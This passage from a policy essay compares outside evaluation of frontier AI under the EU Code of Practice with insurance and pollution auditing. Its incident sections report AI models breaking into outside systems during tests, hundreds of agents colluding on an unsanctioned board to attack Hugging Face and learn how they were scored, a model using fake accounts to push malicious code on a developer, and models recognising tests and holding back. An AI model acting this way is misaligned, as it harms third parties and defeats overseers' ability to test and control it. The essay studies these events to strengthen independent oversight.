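3. Move the threshold. The company may decide that 40 was too cautious and raise the tier to 50. It must record the change and the reasons for it in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out its risk criteria, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

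Reaching a tier doesn't automatically make a risk unacceptable, because the company itself describes how it will use its tiers. The company could therefore accept the result and still release the model within weeks. If it disputes the result, its argument might be reasonable or might reflect its stake in the answer. The evaluators cannot stop the release in either case, but because of their work the company must explain to the AI Office why it is going ahead with a score of 45. Its report would otherwise have contained a score of 20 and a reassuring conclusion.

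If outsiders had found the 45 only after release, the company would have had to update its Model Report, because the finding materially undermines the justification for release. Under the Code, the company would have "a reasonable amount of time" to do this, and customers could keep using the model in the meantime unless the company restricted or withdrew it.

### The dispute over the rule

Under Recital 114 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, developers should carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". While the Code was being drafted, industry asked for external testing to be voluntary.

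The recital's use of "or" supports industry's case. So does the purpose of a code of practice, which is to show companies how to comply with the Act, not add duties that the legislators left out. Supporters of the rule can point to "as appropriate" in the same sentence of the recital. Somebody has to decide when external testing is appropriate, and the Code treats it as appropriate for the most capable models unless they resemble one the company already considers safe.

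A developer that objects to outside testing can also decline to sign the Code, but GovAI notes that the Code also informs the Commission's judgement of companies that have not signed. In October 2026, the AI Office described outside evaluators as a key element in assessing and reducing systemic risk, "as set out in" Article 55 of the Act. That article does not mention outsiders, so the AI Office evidently thinks a company will find it hard to fulfil the article's duty to assess systemic risks without outside help.

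The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) called for independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations. The final text was a compromise that kept the commitment to outside testing but limited it to the model evaluations. Evaluators can therefore confine themselves to running tests, whereas assessors under the earlier wording could have been expected to ask why the dangerous tier begins at 40, or why the scenarios leave out skilled criminal groups.

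The drafters did not explain this change in the final chapter. They had written in March that stakeholder feedback had already led to substantial changes and would shape the last round, so industry's objections may have played a part. There are also practical arguments for the narrower rule. More organisations can run a good hacking test than can judge a company's whole risk assessment, and requiring full assessments might have left many companies relying on the failed-search exemption.

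The chapter's recitals give only broad reasons for outside testing in general. One is the precautionary principle, which matters most where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. Another is that appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art. Both support careful testing, but neither explains why the company's own staff could not do it. The company's interest in a low score is a better argument for using outsiders.

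### What the AI Office can test for itself

The AI Office does not have to rely on evaluators the company chose. The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents it has drawn up under the Act and any other information needed to judge its compliance. In the hacking case, the Commission could ask for the dated drafts that show when the company settled on a threshold of 40.

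The AI Office can also have the model tested. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for testing: the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and a developer that refuses access faces a fine.

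The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) and the computers it runs on. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. When it appoints experts, it must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

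These powers go well beyond what Appendix 3.5 gives evaluators engaged by a Signatory. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and the developer appears to have broken the Act. But the AI Office has to decide to use its powers, whereas outside evaluation under the Code happens by default. The AI Office also doesn't approve models before release, and it may not receive a Model Report until launch day. If the company in the example disputes the score of 45, the AI Office may have to form its own view while customers are already using the model.

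Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. The Code does not require embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's, but the AI Office is looking into them. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on the subject in January. The questions include which internal models and records such evaluators should see, what they may publish, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay their findings.

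## What outside evaluators have found at AI companies

Signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office and often don't have to publish even a summary, so the public can't see what outside evaluators have found under the Code. The available evidence comes from work that AI companies agreed to voluntarily. Much of it concerns one evaluator, METR (a nonprofit in Berkeley, California), and one company, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models). Anthropic may not be typical, since a company that gives critics access and lets them publish is probably more careful than most.

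### Anthropic's first outside reviews

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Alongside the report, Anthropic published an internal review by its employees Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an external review by METR.

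METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) largely confirmed Anthropic's result. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and thought some of the conclusions might be overconfident, but still saw no significant risk of sabotage. Anthropic and METR both revised their documents during the review. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not have been reliable if the developer had been trying to game the review.

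Two further reviews were more critical. In March, METR (2026) examined the sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's evidence about its behaviour. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section on the risks of AI systems automating AI research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion and that its survey evidence was weak.

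Each time, METR expected Anthropic to update the public report. The reviews therefore seem to have improved the company's arguments more than they changed its conclusions. In an appendix to each review, METR described how it had worked and how the review had changed between versions. EIOPA wants insurers to keep a similar record of how the board challenged the ORSA, but METR published its record.

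### The same verdict for different reasons

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

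The case for "low" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has three main supports:

1. Limited capabilities: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. Alignment: the misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and severe misalignment that it has missed is very unlikely, judging by earlier models, the training process and its own tests.
3. Safeguards: monitoring and other controls would probably prevent or limit most of the harm that a misaligned model might attempt.

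METR's best guess was also that the risk was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on their alignment training or the safeguards around them. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

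An auditor might agree that an insurer can pay this year's claims, but only because the weather has been mild. The insurer should still worry about next year. With its three supports, Anthropic could keep rating the risk as low while its models become more capable, as long as alignment and safeguards hold. If METR is right, the rating depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and it loses that support as capabilities grow.

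Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the Risk Report, so they had no new tests to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. Its comments led to minor edits but did not change the conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, although outsiders cannot know what a reviewer facing a veto leaves out.

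### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also covered AI systems that speed up AI research, which could leave less time to notice and fix dangerous developments. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible.

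In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But it thought the report had understated the acceleration, and that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

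Anthropic's sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But most readers would have pictured a number comfortably below two, and they did not learn that Anthropic thought a higher number was plausible. Anthropic made this favourable judgement when disclosing the result rather than when measuring it, so repeating its tests would not have exposed it. METR found it by comparing the company's public statements with its private writing, which an internal auditor could also have done.

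On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing for its stock market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests that METR's review may have played a part.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

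METR drew on a much larger investigation, which it published the same day as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the investigation. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews with employees. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

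Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their main measure was a composite of many benchmark scores:

| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
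| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The second row is more sobering, because METR thought that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, a simple reading of that guess gives

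1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

So even after METR's investigation, "not yet by a factor of 2" could be a fair description of AI's own contribution. With an overall factor of 3, though, the same calculation gives 2.6. The outside evaluators showed that Anthropic had sounded more certain than its evidence allowed, without showing that its claim was false.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Although this figure was alarming, METR treated it as very loose evidence, because someone can set up experiments 12 times faster and still have to wait for the results.

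Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could list what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and reported reaching many of the same conclusions as METR.

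Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing methods for faster AI development could increase risk. But the redactions mean the public has to trust an evaluator instead of a company. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is premature. Auditors can verify accounts because accountants agree on how to measure profit, but AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk, and there is no settled way to test whether a model might undermine human control. Until such standards exist, outside researchers need to see the evidence to work out what they should be.

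Anthropic also influenced what METR studied. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Incidents that companies missed or underplayed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All three happened during cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The company had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of such tests, but the search missed some. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missed transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident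 in them.

Anthropic's own staff found the incident while assembling the records METR had requested. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. An insurer asked to send its full claims file to an outsider might similarly discover a problem before the outsider opened the file.

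The fourth incident also shows what outside reviewers can miss. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose sabotage report METR reviewed in March. Anthropic didn't know about the incident at the time of the review, so METR couldn't have learned about it from the company's documents. The outside firm that had built the tests doesn't appear to have reported the problem either.

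OpenAI's most serious incident led to a fuller outside investigation. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI gave its first account at the end of the month, and METR published its own short investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

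Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that this was much worse than the first announcements implied. They are campaigners who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they are unlikely to judge OpenAI generously, but METR's numbers support them on this point. OpenAI may not have understood the full extent in July, but either way the public learned it from outsiders.

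Outside testers have also looked for weaknesses before anything went wrong. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which testers attacked the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents. In March, a METR employee found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported vulnerabilities at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but that METR has not verified this. An insurer's internal auditor would normally check whether the company had fixed a fault, but an outside evaluator may have no way to do so once the three weeks are over.

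Outside tests can themselves create risks. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI has found no evidence of actual harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both AISI and Anthropic considered Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested.

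### What outsiders can't see

This disagreement matters because a second opinion doesn't help if the model can fool both reviewers. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in all of those. The company and an outside evaluator could each run 1,000 tests and get results that agree but are misleading. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Records of what models do in ordinary use offer some protection, but outside evaluators depend on the company to provide them.

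How much evaluators can find out also depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) distinguishes three levels. The invented hacking test, in which a model solved 20 tasks with one attempt each and 45 with ten, shows what each might add:

| Access level | What evaluators receive | What they could find out in the hacking test |
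|---|---|---|
| 1. Black-box | They can use the model but receive minimal information about it | The model solves 45 tasks if it can keep trying |
| 2. Grey-box | A partial view of how the model works, and substantial information | Some of the 55 failures were refusals or software faults |
| 3. White-box | Access to the model's internals, and comprehensive information | There are signs that the model recognised the test and held back |

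METR's acceleration study doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. METR's staff saw internal records that few outsiders see, but they neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. That was reasonable for a study of how fast a company was improving its models, but it would be a poor way to find out what an attacker could do with one of them.

Outside evaluators are also limited by when they test. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, adds that a company may already be using a dangerous model internally long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's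 own controls. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the embedded work it recommends, but the attack is a strong example in its favour. The Code's main requirement for outside testing has the same weakness, because it applies just before release.

Outside evaluators have tested some finished models. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both before release. These evaluations are probably the closest public counterparts to what the Code requires.

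Outside reviews also cover only some risks. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports deal with misalignment, sabotage and automated research. According to the August report, a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests had a gap that Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. As a result, the company changed its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, which METR had not reviewed, to a worse one.

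Outside evaluators can publish their findings without heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI volunteered for a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating outside human control. Except where noted in the report, the companies removed no information that was important to METR's conclusions. Trade secrets about how to speed up research are probably harder to share than information about safeguards.

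Companies also have a legitimate security reason to limit evaluators' access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds unreleased models or details of how to defeat their safeguards would be a more tempting target.

### Evaluators inside the company

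Embedded evaluators are meant to reduce several of these problems. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous, since bank examiners have legal powers and METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

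EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-member team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what the team publishes, a power it had over the October review. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

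A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company says that they publish independently, but it may redact confidential information and ask for delays. The published terms for three of the arrangements show how much they vary:

| Evaluator | Team and duration | Subject | Publication |
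|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | No company veto; narrow redactions possible |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or their successors' | Public reports, with a right to explain the conditions and limits of the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception | Findings for the company and the public |

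Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, testing and internal use. If a model learned during training to hide bad behaviour, Apollo might see it happen, whereas an evaluator given only the finished model would have to infer it. Apollo considers it essential to have the right to explain the limits of its work. Readers who know that evaluators were refused a document can at least give their conclusions less weight.

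The Transluce project is the closest to an audit of self-assessment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to examine the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests. In the hacking example, such an evaluator would ask why OpenAI's counterpart test had allowed only one attempt per task. Six weeks is a short time to do this at a company with many tests, though it is longer than the 20 business days the Code gives as an example.

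In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organisations credible and is glad that OpenAI is running the pilot voluntarily, but agrees that the company hasn't kept Altman's promise. OpenAI says the pilot fulfils the commitments it made in September under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

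None of these arrangements has yet shown that continuing access produces better findings than a well-run visit. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Participants in the AI Office's January workshop will have only a few months of experience to draw on.

### Insiders who can talk to outsiders

Outside evaluators need employees who will explain what the records mean. METR relied partly on interviews for its acceleration study, and its staff could not have learned from system access alone which numbers a researcher distrusts or which documents to request.

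This makes a dispute at OpenAI relevant to outside review. On 9 October 2026, a week before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported both sides' accounts. According to OpenAI, an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

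The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A company has to be able to punish employees who mishandle secrets, and an employee whose job is talking to evaluators could still break the rules in those conversations. But the dismissals could affect outside review even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A colleague who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations with METR are safe, and may answer only the questions METR asks.

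OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators, published five weeks later, include a section on discussions with employees. Clear rules could help if they tell staff what they may say without asking first. If managers must approve every conversation, the evaluators will mostly hear what the managers already believe.

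## Who chooses, pays and controls the reviewer

HIH's auditors and consulting actuary were outsiders, and that did its policyholders little good. Whether a reviewer works inside or outside a firm is only one clue to how freely they can disagree with it. Independence has at least five parts, and a reviewer can have some of them without the others:

1. Pay: the reviewer doesn't lose money by reaching an unwelcome conclusion.
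2. Management control: the people under review can't give the reviewer orders or decide on their promotion or dismissal.
3. Involvement: the reviewer didn't help to produce the work.
4. Publication: the reviewer can tell people outside the firm what they found.
5. Independence of mind: the reviewer doesn't share the firm's assumptions because of the same training, earlier jobs or friendships.

### How the two sets of rules score

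The Solvency II Delegated Regulation requires insurers to keep each key function free from influences that might stop it from working "in an objective, fair and independent manner". It also bars insurers from linking the bonuses of control staff to the results of the units they check. Internal audit has a stricter duty to stay out of operational work.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an "independent external" evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or on its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the Signatory's control, and the definition lists contracts and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to ensure this.

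The scores below run from 0 (the rules give almost no protection) to 3 (the rules give full protection). They are rough judgements about the rules, and a particular person may do much better or worse.

| Part of independence | Risk function | Actuarial function | Internal audit | Code evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Management control | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Involvement | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
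| Publication | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independence of mind | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The insurer's staff have little financial independence because the company pays their salaries and their bonuses may still depend on its overall profit. The Code's evaluator has more, since the Code's definition rules out financial dependence. But the definition doesn't specify when a fee creates dependence, so an evaluator that earns a tenth of its income from one Signatory can't tell from the text whether it qualifies.

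Internal audit scores higher than the outside evaluator on involvement. Auditors may not review their own recent work, but the Code's definition doesn't clearly exclude a consultant who helped the Signatory design its hacking test. The risk function scores 0 because it usually writes the ORSA. Its ability to report directly to the board does little to make up for that, so adding up the columns would be misleading.

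None of the insurer's functions has a right to publish. The Code's evaluators have a limited right to publish after a model's release, but before then, whether they can publish depends on their contracts.

Independence of mind is the hardest part to write into a rule. Actuaries belong to a profession with its own standards, which gives them some distance from their employer, but they learned the same methods as the colleagues they check. AI evaluators come from a small field in which many people know each other. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps how wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and how staff move between all three.

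Some of these ties may push reviewers away from leniency. Much of the charitable money comes from people worried about an AI catastrophe, so the evaluators it pays for may be more alarmed than the average expert. A useful test, which Bak-Coleman quotes from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a reviewer's conflicts would trust the assessment materially less.

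### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying reviewers concerns factory pollution. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced a system in which plants with high pollution potential hire private auditors. The auditors visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator.

The system already had safeguards that look stricter than the Code's. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

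The audit system still worked badly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. Some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. Several of those with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

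The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010:

1. Random assignment: the researchers allocated auditors to plants, so a plant could no longer pick its own.
2. Central payment: auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a common pool.
3. Back-checks: a second team measured emissions again after a random 20% of visits, usually within about a week.

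In the second year, the auditors' fee also depended on their accuracy. The least accurate third received 35,000 rupees per plant, and the most accurate third received 52,500.

Under the normal system, auditors reported soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for most plants, but the second teams found few plants in that range.

| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Second team's readings just under the limit |
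|---|---|---|
| Normal system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The reforms therefore reduced misreporting without ending it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a research summary, finds that across all pollutants, auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. This was a fall of 80%, from roughly 29% of readings to 6%.

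Plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report. According to 3ie, a research funder that supported the study, the regulator changed its rules in response to make audits independent.

A second experiment, run alongside the first, doubled official inspections at randomly selected plants from about two to four a year. The inspectors found more violations, but in the preliminary results these plants did not significantly reduce their pollution. Duflo and colleagues think this was because any penalty still required several more steps. Similarly, reading ORSAs more often may achieve little for insurance supervisors if insurers face few consequences for overly optimistic projections.

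Applying these results to insurers or AI developers takes some care. The researchers introduced the three reforms together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The new fee was also nearly double what plants had been paying, and some of the improvement may have come from auditors being able to afford the work. The original system was close to outright fraud, and there is no evidence of anything similar among AI evaluators, so the same reforms would probably have a smaller effect on them.

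How much a back-check can show also depends on the subject of the audit. A second team can measure a chimney again within days, and another evaluator can rerun a hacking test, so back-checks would suit the Code quite well. For an ORSA, a back-check could confirm that the insurer used its own claims data properly, but it couldn't prove the 3% figure wrong, because nobody can measure claims inflation three years in advance.

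In Gujarat, well-qualified auditors filed false reports for years because the plants they audited were their customers. The failure of these safeguards is what is most worrying for the Code, which also relies on evaluators' qualifications while letting the company choose the evaluator.

### Insurers' auditors and actuaries

Evidence from insurance is more encouraging about reviewers paid by the firm. In *The Association between External Monitoring and Earnings Management in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry*, Jennifer Gaver and Jeffrey Paterson (2001) studied American insurers at a time when outside auditors examined their accounts and actuaries certified their claims reserves. Earlier research had shown that financially weak insurers tended to reserve too little for claims, which made them look healthier than they were.

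Gaver and Paterson confirmed this, but found that the practice essentially disappeared among weak insurers whose auditor and actuary both came from one of the Big Six, then the largest accounting firms. The insurers had chosen and paid these reviewers. A large firm has hundreds of other clients and a reputation to protect, so losing one insurer would harm it less than approving reserves that soon prove inadequate.

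The study shows an association, but a weak insurer willing to hire two demanding reviewers may already have been more honest. The study examines claims reserves, which are very similar to the technical provisions that an EU insurer's actuaries calculate. They are less similar to the ORSA's projections, which depend on business the insurer hasn't yet written.

It carries over poorly to AI because no evaluator resembles a Big Six firm. The Code also applies to only a few companies. If there are ten possible clients, losing one removes a tenth of an evaluator's market, and the other nine may have heard that it is difficult to work with. The evaluator does have a reputation to protect, but the outcomes that would show whether its judgement was right may be years away or may never happen, whereas under-reserving shows up when the claims come in.

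### Bias that reviewers don't notice

A reviewer who wants to be honest can still lean towards the client. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2006) argue that most auditors who go easy on a client don't do so deliberately. In what they call "moral seduction", an auditor gives the client the benefit of the doubt in one small matter after another over the years, and comes to see the accounts as the client does. Fines and lawsuits may deter lying, but they can't deter this bias because auditors don't know they have it.

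Their article mainly sets out a theory that draws on earlier psychological research. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore, describes an experiment that tests part of the theory. The researchers gave five ambiguous cases to 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm. Half imagined that the company under review had hired them, and half that a business dealing with that company had. The first group was on average about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules.

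The auditors in the experiment had no real client and nothing to gain, so merely imagining whose side they were on was enough to produce the effect. A real relationship might have a stronger effect because it lasts for years and involves money. But in real audits, colleagues review the auditors' work and courts may examine it later, and the experiment included neither check.

This research applies to both regimes because it concerns how people judge ambiguous evidence. An insurer's actuary has to decide whether the garage contracts will hold down repair costs, and an AI evaluator has to decide whether a model that found a weakness in a network but failed to exploit it has solved the task. If the evaluator counts ten such near-successes as failures, a score of 55 becomes 45. A scoring rule fixed before anyone sees the results limits this discretion more than a declaration of interests does.

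### Four reviewers who are hard to classify

When an insurer outsources its internal audit, the reviewer is external in the ordinary sense, but EU law still treats the work as internal audit. Suppose an accounting firm that earns €20 million a year does the audit for €200,000 a year. The insurer supplies 1% of the firm's income, so the firm could lose the contract without much harm. The partner who manages the account, and whose bonus depends on keeping it, may worry more about losing it. The insurer could probably also replace the firm more easily than an employee.

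An evaluator that the Signatory pays has a similar problem, even if its contract promises the same fee whatever it finds. Suppose that it earns €300,000 for each test and that the company plans four more models. After a mild report, the chance of getting each of those contracts is 90%, but after a harsh one it is 50%:

4 × €300,000 × (0.9 − 0.5) = €480,000

A harsh report costs this evaluator more than it earns from the current test. Random assignment would remove that loss, because the next contract would no longer depend on the last report. Back-checks would make a mild report risky too. If a mild report had a 20% chance of being exposed, and that would cost the evaluator €3 million in future work, the expected loss would be €600,000, enough to make an honest report the more profitable choice. All these figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a fixed fee alone doesn't solve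 the problem.

Some evaluators rely on donations instead of fees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that it had not carried out any paid evaluations by early November. However, Transluce reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These gifts were unrestricted, and Transluce excludes staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. The Code's definition may not cover the donors because they are not the Signatory, although their wealth depends largely on their employer's value.

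Even METR's unpaid study of Anthropic depended on the company's permission. The Code requires the Signatory to give evaluators access, so its ban on operational dependence can't rule out relying on the company for that access. A more sensible question is whether the company can withdraw access because it dislikes the findings. The Code protects the evaluator's access during a test, but it doesn't oblige a Signatory to appoint the same evaluator again.

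METR's experience is mildly reassuring on this point. Anthropic gave it more access even after it had criticised the company's risk reports. But this is one evaluator and one company, at a time when AI companies were under public pressure to give outsiders access. If another evaluator had softened its wording in the hope of being invited back, nobody else would know. METR also secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and, according to METR, whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. An evaluator with that right can warn readers about a redaction even if it fails to prevent it.

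Former employees are often the most capable evaluators, because they know the company from the inside. They may also still own shares, have friends on the team under review or hope to return. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives examples from published evaluations:

- One member of METR's team for the Anthropic study was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The study's checklist answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was correct.
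- A researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI. The checklist for that report didn't mention the earlier job.
- A former OpenAI consultant was a co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model.

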